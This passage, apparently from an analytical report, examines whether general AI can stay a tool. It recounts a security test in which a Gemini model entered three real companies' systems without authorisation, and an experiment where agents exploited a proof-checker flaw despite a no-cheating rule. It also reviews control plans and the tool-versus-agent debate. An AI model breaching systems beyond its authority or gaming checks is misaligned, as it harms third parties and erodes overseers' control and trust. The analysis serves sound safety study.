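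Irregular notified Google in late July, about two months after the event. Whatever made the model stop in May evidently didn't alert Google. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team made sure the three companies knew and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. The public learned of the incident about seven weeks later. Google said it hadn't announced it sooner because Gemini's safety mechanisms had ultimately stopped the model, according to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*. Irregular told Sabin that the same problems in its testing had led to similar incidents with other laboratories' models, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that it had since fixed the problems.

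Some points remain unclear or in dispute:

- When the model stopped. Qazinform reports that it stopped before completing the action, and BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* that it stopped after accessing each system. Both could be right if "the action" means retrieving the information.
- What stopped it. Most reports credit the model's own judgement, but "safety mechanisms" could also mean separate software.
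- Whether it should have had internet access. Irregular said it shouldn't. But a source told Axios that the laboratories and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for these evaluations, which typically did allow internet access.
- Why there were three companies. A shared name easily explains one wrong target, but it is harder to see how it led to three.

### A faulty test or an agent out of bounds

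Kerns writes that the details of the Gemini incidents point to human error. Google told reporters that it did not consider the incidents an example of misalignment, because the model stopped. Both views treat Gemini roughly like a locksmith who is hired to get into a mock office but given a real business's address, and who picks the lock, sees family photographs on the desk, and leaves. Most people would blame whoever gave her the address.

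The other reading starts from the fact that nobody had authorised the model to enter these three companies. A careful agent would have checked whose systems these were before breaking in, but on most accounts the model worked that out only afterwards. The evidence must have been available, since the model eventually found it. Gabriel and colleagues require an assistant to follow its user's expectations as well as the instructions, and Irregular can't have expected its test to reach a real business.

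The known facts favour the first reading as an explanation of how the model ended up there, but they don't settle whether it should have checked before going in. Google and Irregular are the most likely to have records that would settle this.

| What to find out | Would suggest a faulty test | Would suggest an agent exceeding its authority |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions | They named a company and set no limits on where to look | They told the model to stay inside the test environment |
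| The model's written reasoning before each entry | It contains no sign that the company might be real | It raises that possibility, and the model goes ahead anyway |
| The order of events | Three separate runs, each starting afresh | One run, which continued to a second company after identifying the first as real |
| What ended each entry | The model stopped unprompted | Other software or a person blocked it |
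| Other runs with the same access | The model usually recognised real companies and kept out | The model often went in, and sometimes carried on |

The last row matters because there were only three incidents. A model that stops only half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of stopping in all three.

Adkins's comment could support either reading. According to The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test*, she said in a statement to Reuters that the episodes underline the need to train powerful models to behave responsibly. She may have meant that good training is why the model stopped. But she may also have meant that the model was part of the problem, since otherwise fixing the test would have been enough.

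### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

Google says the incident wasn't misalignment, a term its researchers have defined. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts AI risks by who, if anyone, intends the harm. In *misuse*, a user deliberately instructs the system to do something harmful that its developer doesn't want. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. The fourth group, *structural* risks, covers harm that arises among many people, organisations or systems when no single one is at fault.

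*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is asked to book cinema tickets and breaks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. This is misalignment, because the customer only wanted to see a film. If she had told the agent to take other people's seats, it would have been misuse. If the agent had unknowingly booked an occupied seat because the cinema's seating plan was out of date, it would have been a mistake, though someone would still have lost a seat.

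Misuse and misalignment need different remedies. A developer can reduce misuse by controlling who gets access to a dangerous ability. That wouldn't help the people who lost their seats to the misaligned agent, because its user was the sort of customer the developer wanted. The developer has to change how the agent behaves or detect its misbehaviour as it happens. In their overview of these risks, Shah and colleagues give the main driver of misuse as "The user is an adversary" and that of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary".

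On Google's account, the Irregular incident was a mistake, because the model took the three companies for part of the exercise. That doesn't fit the paper's definition perfectly, since the paper reserves the term for a short sequence of outputs, and getting into a protected system may take a long one. The paper also interprets "knowingly" very broadly. A model counts as knowing if it has learned an "instinctive" bias, or if training has taught it to believe honestly that some harmful action is good. If hundreds of practice exercises had taught Gemini to treat any system it could reach as part of the game, it could sincerely class a real company as a target, and its developers might still have to call that misalignment. So neither the model's sincere belief nor the fact that it stopped is enough for Google to rule out misalignment.

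Shah and colleagues leave mistakes outside the scope of their paper. They focus on harm serious enough to affect humanity as a whole, and they expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to prevent mistakes on that scale. The May incident did far less damage than that, but it happened during a test, which is awkward for a plan that relies on ordinary safety engineering to prevent mistakes.

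### What the plans take for granted

Shah and colleagues' April 2025 paper plans for systems at the "Exceptional" level on Morris and colleagues' scale, the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Morris and colleagues thought fully autonomous agents became possible at that level. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build systems at this level by 2030, and they see no fundamental obstacle to systems well beyond human ability.

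If they are right, people will have trouble judging what the systems do. When AlphaGo played Move 37 in 2016, even expert Go players didn't see at first how good it was. A scientist reviewing an agent's plan could have similar trouble telling a brilliant step from a harmful one. The paper therefore proposes using AI systems to help people find flaws in other systems' work. It also assumes that progress may speed up sharply once AI automates research, which could leave people little time to respond to problems. But it expects AI's abilities to rise fairly smoothly with the computing power and research effort put in, so that researchers can find faulty assumptions as they go.

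The paper proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model that pursues the goals they intend. In case that fails, they also limit what the model can reach and monitor what it does, much as a company guards against an employee it can't fully trust. The paper's suggestions for training include teaching a model to tell users what it is doing and to check with them before important, irreversible actions, as Google later promised Spark would do.

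Shah and colleagues describe several arguments a developer could make that these defences are enough. The simplest is that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. They considered this argument appropriate for the models of early 2025 but warned that it might stop applying soon. The next is that people would notice harmful behaviour and correct it in time. A third is based on the incentives in training. The most ambitious would require understanding the model's inner workings well enough to certify it, which they say is still far off. They call the paper a roadmap and say many research problems remain open.

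The May incident doesn't disprove the first argument. Sabin describes the model's techniques as basic, and three entries with no reported damage fall far short of severe harm. The incident casts more doubt on the second argument, because correcting harm in time depends on hearing about it promptly, and Google heard two months late. An outside firm was running that test, so the delay is weak evidence of how well Google monitors its own products. But outside tests will also need to report harm promptly if Hassabis gets the standards body he asked for in July, which would test agents for deception and attempts to get round guardrails.

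Google DeepMind carries out its plan for misuse through its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on severe risks. The company tests whether a model has a dangerous ability and adds safeguards if it does. By April 2025 the Framework also had a section on misalignment, written with advice from two nonprofit research groups, Apollo and Redwood Research, according to Dragan and colleagues. Testing for abilities suits the problem of misuse, since a criminal can only use an ability that the model has. It is less informative about misalignment, because a test can show that a model is able to enter a company's systems without showing whether it would do so unasked.

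In June 2026 the company published a roadmap for controlling its agents, on the assumption that one might work against the company. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the roadmap as treating agents "less like software tools and more like potential insider threats". The wording is Axios', but it fits the April paper's comparison with an employee nobody can fully trust. The company can take this precaution without predicting that its agents will work against it, but it would have no reason to take such a precaution with a tool like a calculator.

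The company's leaders tend to describe losing control of AI as a future danger. The DeepMind Institute opened two days before Google confirmed the May incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's launch essay lists cybersecurity as a current concern but mentions loss of control only in connection with "future self-improving systems".

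### A hundred agents told not to cheat

A Google DeepMind experiment that became public in September is documented with much of the detail that outsiders lack about the May incident. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how six researchers set 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, in order to see how the agents would collaborate. The agents could message one another and study every accepted proof in a shared library. They were told not to cheat, and that the system would detect cheating and give no credit for it.

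In just under an hour the agents legitimately solved 37 of the problems. Then one of them found a flaw in the software that checked the proofs. Others learned from the library how to exploit it, and within half an hour the agents had cheated on the remaining 34. Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 14 took part. Nine of these dismissed the rule outright, and five refused at first but later cheated. The other 24 objected by warning other agents, reporting the flaw or organising a boycott. The remaining 62 agents never noticed the cheating.

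The set-up was partly to blame here too. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the researchers describe the checking system as lightweight. Each problem also went to the first agent to submit an accepted proof, so honest agents had fewer and fewer left to solve. But the agents had an explicit rule, and some wrote down their reasons for breaking it. One, seeing others go unpunished, reasoned that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". These agents knowingly acted against the developers' stated intent, even if the only harm was some worthless proofs. The researchers classify this as specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of a test while defeating its purpose. Dragan and colleagues had named specification gaming as one way misalignment can arise.

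The researchers argue that fixing the bug is not enough, because people who patch each flaw will always be chasing faster and more persistent agents. They are more interested in how a group of agents might enforce its own rules. The objectors give them some reason for hope, since nobody had told those agents to police the others. But the same model, under the same rule, produced both the objectors and the cheats, so one Gemini agent's good behaviour is weak evidence of how the next will behave. This is another reason not to rely heavily on the three times the model stopped in May.

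The agents that objected sent complaints through a feedback channel that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody was monitoring it during the run. By the time the researchers read the complaints, the cheating agents had taken every remaining problem.

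## Can a general AI system remain a tool?

The Gemini model that entered three companies' systems in May could do so because it could send commands to other people's computers. A system that only gave advice would have needed someone else to break in. Researchers have disputed since at least 2012 whether a very capable system could stay limited to giving advice, and two DeepMind founders are named in the early exchanges.

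### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for assuming that any AGI would act on its own. His argument, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts with the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. The user then decides whether to drive it.

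Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as programs with the same first step. Both calculate

$$A^{*} = \arg\max_{A} P(A, D)$$

which means the action $A$ that would do most to raise some quantity $P$, given the data $D$. For the Lisbon traveller, $P$ might combine a hotel's price with its distance from her meeting. An agent then carries out $A^{*}$. A tool explains $A^{*}$ to her, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. From this he argues:

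1. In nearly all software, working out the best action is a separate step from carrying it out.
2. Programmers can therefore replace the second step with one that displays the results.
3. A program that only calculates and displays has no aim of its own, so it has no reason to trick anyone.
4. An AGI built this way could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than one that acts.

He also considered the worry that a system has to act to collect data. His tool takes the data $D$ as fixed and lists for the user what other information would help. People could let it run some kinds of search unsupervised once they had reviewed enough of its proposals.

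Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that both steps are harder than they sound. No computer can score every possible action, so a system that beats people at hard problems has to invent better ways of searching. Researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20. He argued that a system that did this work alone would be doing original computer science and would closely resemble an agent internally.

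Displaying a result also involves a choice, because a plan can be explained in many ways and the developer has to define what makes an explanation good. Suppose a system gets credit when its user's expectations come true. It could convince a shopkeeper that her business will fail, causing her to give up and making the forecast correct. If it gets credit for good outcomes instead, it might mislead her into producing them. The third premise fails in both cases, even though the program takes no action.

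The user also has to understand the system's explanation. If she asks a chess computer why she should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. This problem hardly matters to a traveller choosing from a list of five hotels, because she can judge them herself. It matters most for the advice that would make an AGI worth having. Yudkowsky accepted that an advice-only system might be the best design, but he denied that this was obvious or that it would spare developers the difficult work on safety.

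The views of DeepMind's founders appear in this dispute only as others reported them. Karnofsky thought Shane Legg had pictured something like a tool AGI in comments on an earlier essay. Yudkowsky listed Hassabis among the leading AGI researchers who did not think tool AI was the obvious answer. If Yudkowsky was right, Hassabis can still call AGI a tool now without contradicting that view, because he uses "tool" more broadly than Karnofsky, whose definition covers AlphaFold but not Spark.

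Karnofsky announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016) that he had become less confident in the tool approach. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his technical reasons. Reinforcement learning had made it look much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Deep learning had also made it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers, which he had been counting on being able to do. He still thought the approach had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

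### Do agents win in the market?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that even a safe and workable tool AI would lose out to agents. His economic reason is that people want results. A driver, for example, would rather be taken to her destination than given good directions. And as software gets faster, the person who approves its work takes up a growing share of the total time.

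If her checks take a fraction $h$ of the time and the software becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k} \le \frac{1}{h}$$

Suppose a booking takes ten minutes, nine for the software to make it and one for the traveller to check it. If the software becomes nine times faster, the booking takes two minutes, and her check is half of that. Further improvements to the software can't more than double the speed unless she stops checking. A company that removes the check can therefore complete bookings faster than one that keeps it.

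Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. By his account, from about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

The reply is that speed matters more in some jobs than in others. A share-trading firm can lose money in the second it takes someone to read a prompt, but a traveller loses little by spending a minute on a payment page, and she might catch a wrong date. Booking a holiday also differs from chess, which has a fixed definition of winning. The traveller knows things about what she wants that the agent doesn't, so she may still have something to contribute as the agent improves. Gwern himself accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could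 slow the adoption of agents.

*Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a discussion held 11 years after Karnofsky's post, credits him with partly foreseeing generative AI. But it finds that Gwern's prediction seemed to be winning, because companies were turning their models into agents as fast as they could. Google has since released Spark and made it free in six countries, though the fall in ChatGPT Agent's users showed that demand for agents hasn't been uniform. The market has moved toward systems that choose their own steps, as Gwern predicted, but much less toward systems that pay without approval, since both Spark and auto browse still ask first.

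That could change without anyone deciding to abandon approvals. In the comments on Karnofsky's original post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator describes how he automates his own work. He writes a program that answers a question, and when the answers prove reliable, he lets the program act on them with as little human input as possible. He says it took long experience and many errors to learn to do this safely, and he still gets surprises. A user who clicks "always allow" after twenty good results does much the same thing, as would anyone who followed Karnofsky's advice to drop reviews that had become unnecessary.

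### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's other argument is about learning, and it would apply even if nobody wanted an agent for errands:

1. A system learns faster if it can choose what to look at, what to try and how long to spend on it.
2. Choosing well is a matter of selecting actions, and the methods that teach a system to act can teach it this too.
3. A system that may not act gives up these gains, so it will end up less intelligent, even as an adviser.

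A chemist who wants to find, to within a tenth of a degree, the temperature between 0 and 100 at which a glue stops holding would need about a thousand tests at random temperatures. If she can pick each temperature after seeing the last result, she can halve the range every time and finish in ten tests, because $2^{10} = 1024$. In problems of this kind, choosing each test this way reduces the number of examples needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The difference is even greater for a robot arm, because a recording of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, and a system could study it forever without learning to pick up a cup.

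Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent performs at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing but talk, in which case it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it should do nothing, and it concerns only performance, not safety.

Gwern's broad definition of acting weakens his larger argument. He includes a network's choice of which part of an image to process, and AlphaGo's practice games against itself. A system could do both without any means of affecting the world outside its computer. In the glue example, software could suggest the ten temperatures while the chemist ran the tests, much as Co-Scientist proposes experiments for a laboratory. She would lose time, but the system would learn just as much from each result. Gwern gives good reasons to let a system choose its data and practise in simulations, but they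 aren't reasons to give it the means to act in the outside world, such as by spending money.

Language models have since been a large test of whether general ability requires acting. In McDowell's transcript, Hassabis says probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers, the networks behind these models, worked for language. He says a system could learn language from the internet alone, "without having to act in the world". He suspects that feedback from human testers supplied some of the missing contact with reality. The early chatbots had broad knowledge but took almost no actions, which is close to what Karnofsky had predicted.

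Other evidence supports Gwern's view. SIMA 2 became much better at an unfamiliar game by playing it, and Hassabis lists long-term planning among the things AGI still needs. Gwern also noticed that GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent when prompted. So a model can pick up agent-like behaviour even if its training leaves out actions. Acting was evidently unnecessary for broad knowledge, but it does seem to help with long tasks in changing surroundings, which are the tasks Google wants an assistant to do.

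### Designs without a general agent

Three researchers have proposed ways to get most of the benefits of AGI without one system that knows everything and acts everywhere. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, describes "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). These are a collection of systems that together can do any task. One might translate, another might design circuits, and others would develop new services as people needed them. The products could include agents, but no single agent would have to do everything or rewrite itself.

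In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler called the model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". As a description it has had mixed success. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. A commenter in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that development has moved towards one huge, unified system. In his review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler admits that he had expected specialised systems, but one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He still knows of no persuasive case for powerful unitary agents, though he thinks developers will probably build them.

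Google's products provide some evidence for both sides. Co-Scientist has separate agents for generating, reviewing and ranking hypotheses, as Drexler might have designed it, but the same Gemini model runs them all. Sharing a model matters for safety because Drexler wants AI critics to differ from the systems they check and to keep no memory of earlier dealings with them. The hundred agents in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment all ran on one model and shared a library, where some learned how to cheat.

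Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build AI that is not an agent. In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions, with an explicit measure of its uncertainty. The system would be intelligent but have no goals and no means of acting. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The system could also serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the probability was too high. Yudkowsky's shopkeeper remains a difficult case for this design, because even an honest forecast can change what happens.

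Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, would permit agents as long as they don't combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. "Keep the Future Human" (2025) describes AGI with all three as the dangerous kind. AlphaFold has great ability in one narrow field, and a self-driving car adds autonomy but can't do unrelated tasks. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties, and governments to stop them from building systems that have all three. Hassabis's AGI would be general and intelligent by definition, so under this scheme it could not also be highly autonomous.

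Applied to a universal assistant, the proposals would have quite different effects:

| Proposal | What the Lisbon traveller could still get | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool AI | A ranked list of hotels, with reasons | An assistant that makes the booking |
| Drexler's AI services | A booking from a service with a set budget and an end date | One lasting agent that holds her whole context and pursues her goals on every device |
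| Bengio's Scientist AI | The odds that her meeting will move, or a veto on another system's risky purchase | An assistant with goals, or any means of acting on them |
| Aguirre's tools | A capable adviser on any subject, or an independent agent that handles only hotels | An assistant that is highly capable, works in every domain and acts unsupervised |

A commenter on Karnofsky's argument in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* notes that someone can fairly easily turn an advice-only tool into an agent with a short program that prompts it for the best next action, carries out that action, reports the result and repeats. Google DeepMind's computer-use software has this structure. The model proposes a click, and ordinary code performs it. On Karnofsky's definition, the model is a tool, and adding code that any competent developer could write makes the finished product an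 agent. An advice-only AGI would stay that way only if somebody controlled who could connect it to other systems, and to which ones.

### Authority that someone can take back

If the limits have to come from outside the model, perhaps they can also keep an agent under control. A traveller who links her card to an assistant can set a spending limit, check the statement and unlink the card. On this view, the assistant remains her tool as long as she can narrow or withdraw its authority.

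Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest defence of this position in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They distinguish a system's capability from its power. A very capable system can do little to the world unless people give it access, and organisations already know how to limit access, audit decisions and install automatic cut-offs. Companies have a commercial reason to do so, because badly controlled systems make expensive mistakes. People could therefore supervise systems that outperform them, as a company's board supervises engineers whose work it couldn't do.

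The argument depends on someone noticing the problem in time. Withdrawing an agent's authority prevents it from sending more emails but doesn't recall those it has already sent. Google learned of the May break-ins two months late, and nobody was reading the complaints while a group of its agents cheated. One of Spark's two stop buttons may leave the task running. People could fix each of these faults, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would say, but a tool that needs several such fixes before its owner can control it isn't yet under control.

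Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face take the opposite side in "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025). They argue that the more control people give a system, the greater the risks to people. They rank systems on a scale from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to one that writes and runs new code by itself. They object to systems at the top of the scale and accept agents over which people keep meaningful control.

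Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about less than their papers' titles suggest. When Gemini investigated the electricity bill, it wrote and ran its own scripts, which Mitchell and colleagues place at the top of their autonomy scale. But it did so inside an isolated machine, other software checked the commands, and the customer had to approve any new contract. Both sides could accept that arrangement. They would disagree about an assistant that could widen its own permissions, or one whose owner had stopped reading the approval prompts.

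In late 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor qualified their case in a joint article with researchers behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years. The two groups agreed that "strong AGI" would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it in the near future. Narayanan and Kapoor expect strong AGI to take much longer. Hassabis, however, said at Stanford that he expected AGI in about 2030, give or take a year, and by October his estimate was earlier still. He therefore can't simply adopt their defence of the word "tool", which assumes a slower timetable than his.

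### The race that chatbots started

Hassabis blames competition for the industry's turn away from specialised systems. At Stanford, he described a slower, CERN-like plan in which researchers would have criticised one another's ideas and made sure they understood each step. Chatbots instead gave companies a product they could improve by spending more on engineering. He calls the resulting competition "pretty life or death" for the companies, and the United States and China are also competing with each other.

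The first chatbots were close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, since they answered questions and left any action to people. Their popularity set off the race that is now producing agents. In 2012, Karnofsky considered that people might build agents to gain power over their rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would ignore advice on safe design, and that the remedy was security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents. He said much less about companies building agents because customers want tasks done for them.

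Hassabis compares the laboratories' position to a prisoners' dilemma. With invented scores for how well one laboratory does, where higher is better, it looks like this:

| | The other laboratory waits | The other laboratory releases |
|---|---|---|
| This laboratory waits to test | 3 | 1 |
| This laboratory releases | 4 | 2 |

Each laboratory does better by releasing, whatever the other does. If both release, each gets a payoff of 2, but each would get 3 if both waited. An agreement to wait that each could trust would therefore make both better off. Hassabis's proposal for a standards body that might coordinate a slowdown is consistent with this analysis.

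Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, rejects the comparison. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he tells Wiblin that some of those in the race don't want to slow down at all. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may be willing to run them. For such a laboratory, the 3 in the table might be a 1. It would then prefer racing even to a perfectly reliable agreement, and only a rule it couldn't refuse would slow it. Karnofsky also thinks that if everyone who worried about safety left the field, progress would slow only slightly.

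Both men have an interest in their accounts, since Karnofsky's supports his employer's decision to keep competing and Hassabis's blames the situation rather than any one company, including his own. They could both be right about different laboratories. Hassabis says the leaders all want to avoid a catastrophe, but a leader can want that and still underestimate the danger.

Competition also explains the speed of AI development better than it explains the goal. The CERN plan still ended with AGI, and DeepMind's Atari and Go programs were agents years before anyone was selling chatbots. Without the race, researchers would have had more time to show what specialised systems could do and to understand general ones, but they would still have had to decide whether to let a general system act.

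### Who answers for a wrong booking

People usually hold a tool's user responsible for what she does with it, and its manufacturer responsible for defects. Courts don't have to hold the user responsible for most of an assistant's mistakes just because the assistant is called a tool. Nor does calling it an agent require them to hold the software responsible, which can't pay compensation.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned a passenger whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested, in the Canadian tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot only gave information, so it was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, yet the tribunal didn't hold the person using it responsible.

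A fairer test is who controlled the choice that went wrong. Suppose the Lisbon traveller ends up with a room for 12 May instead of 21 May. If she typed the wrong date, the mistake is hers. If the model misread her request, its developer was in the best position to prevent that. If a travel company built the booking service and switched off the confirmation prompt, it removed her chance to catch the error. She might share the blame if she approved a prompt that clearly showed the date, but hardly if it showed only the price. Calling the system a "tool" doesn't help assign blame in any of these cases, and it could hide the differences between them.

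The law on human agents is a better guide in some respects. If the traveller had hired a travel agent, she would generally have had to honour any booking the agent made within the authority she gave him, and he might have had to pay for one that went beyond it. Software has no money of its own, so when it exceeds its authority, the loss has to fall on the traveller, the hotel or one of the companies that supplied the assistant.

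Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An injured person wouldn't have to prove that the developer had been careless. A developer could reduce its liability by leaving out one of the three properties, so a company that described its AGI as a tool would have a financial reason to build it as one.
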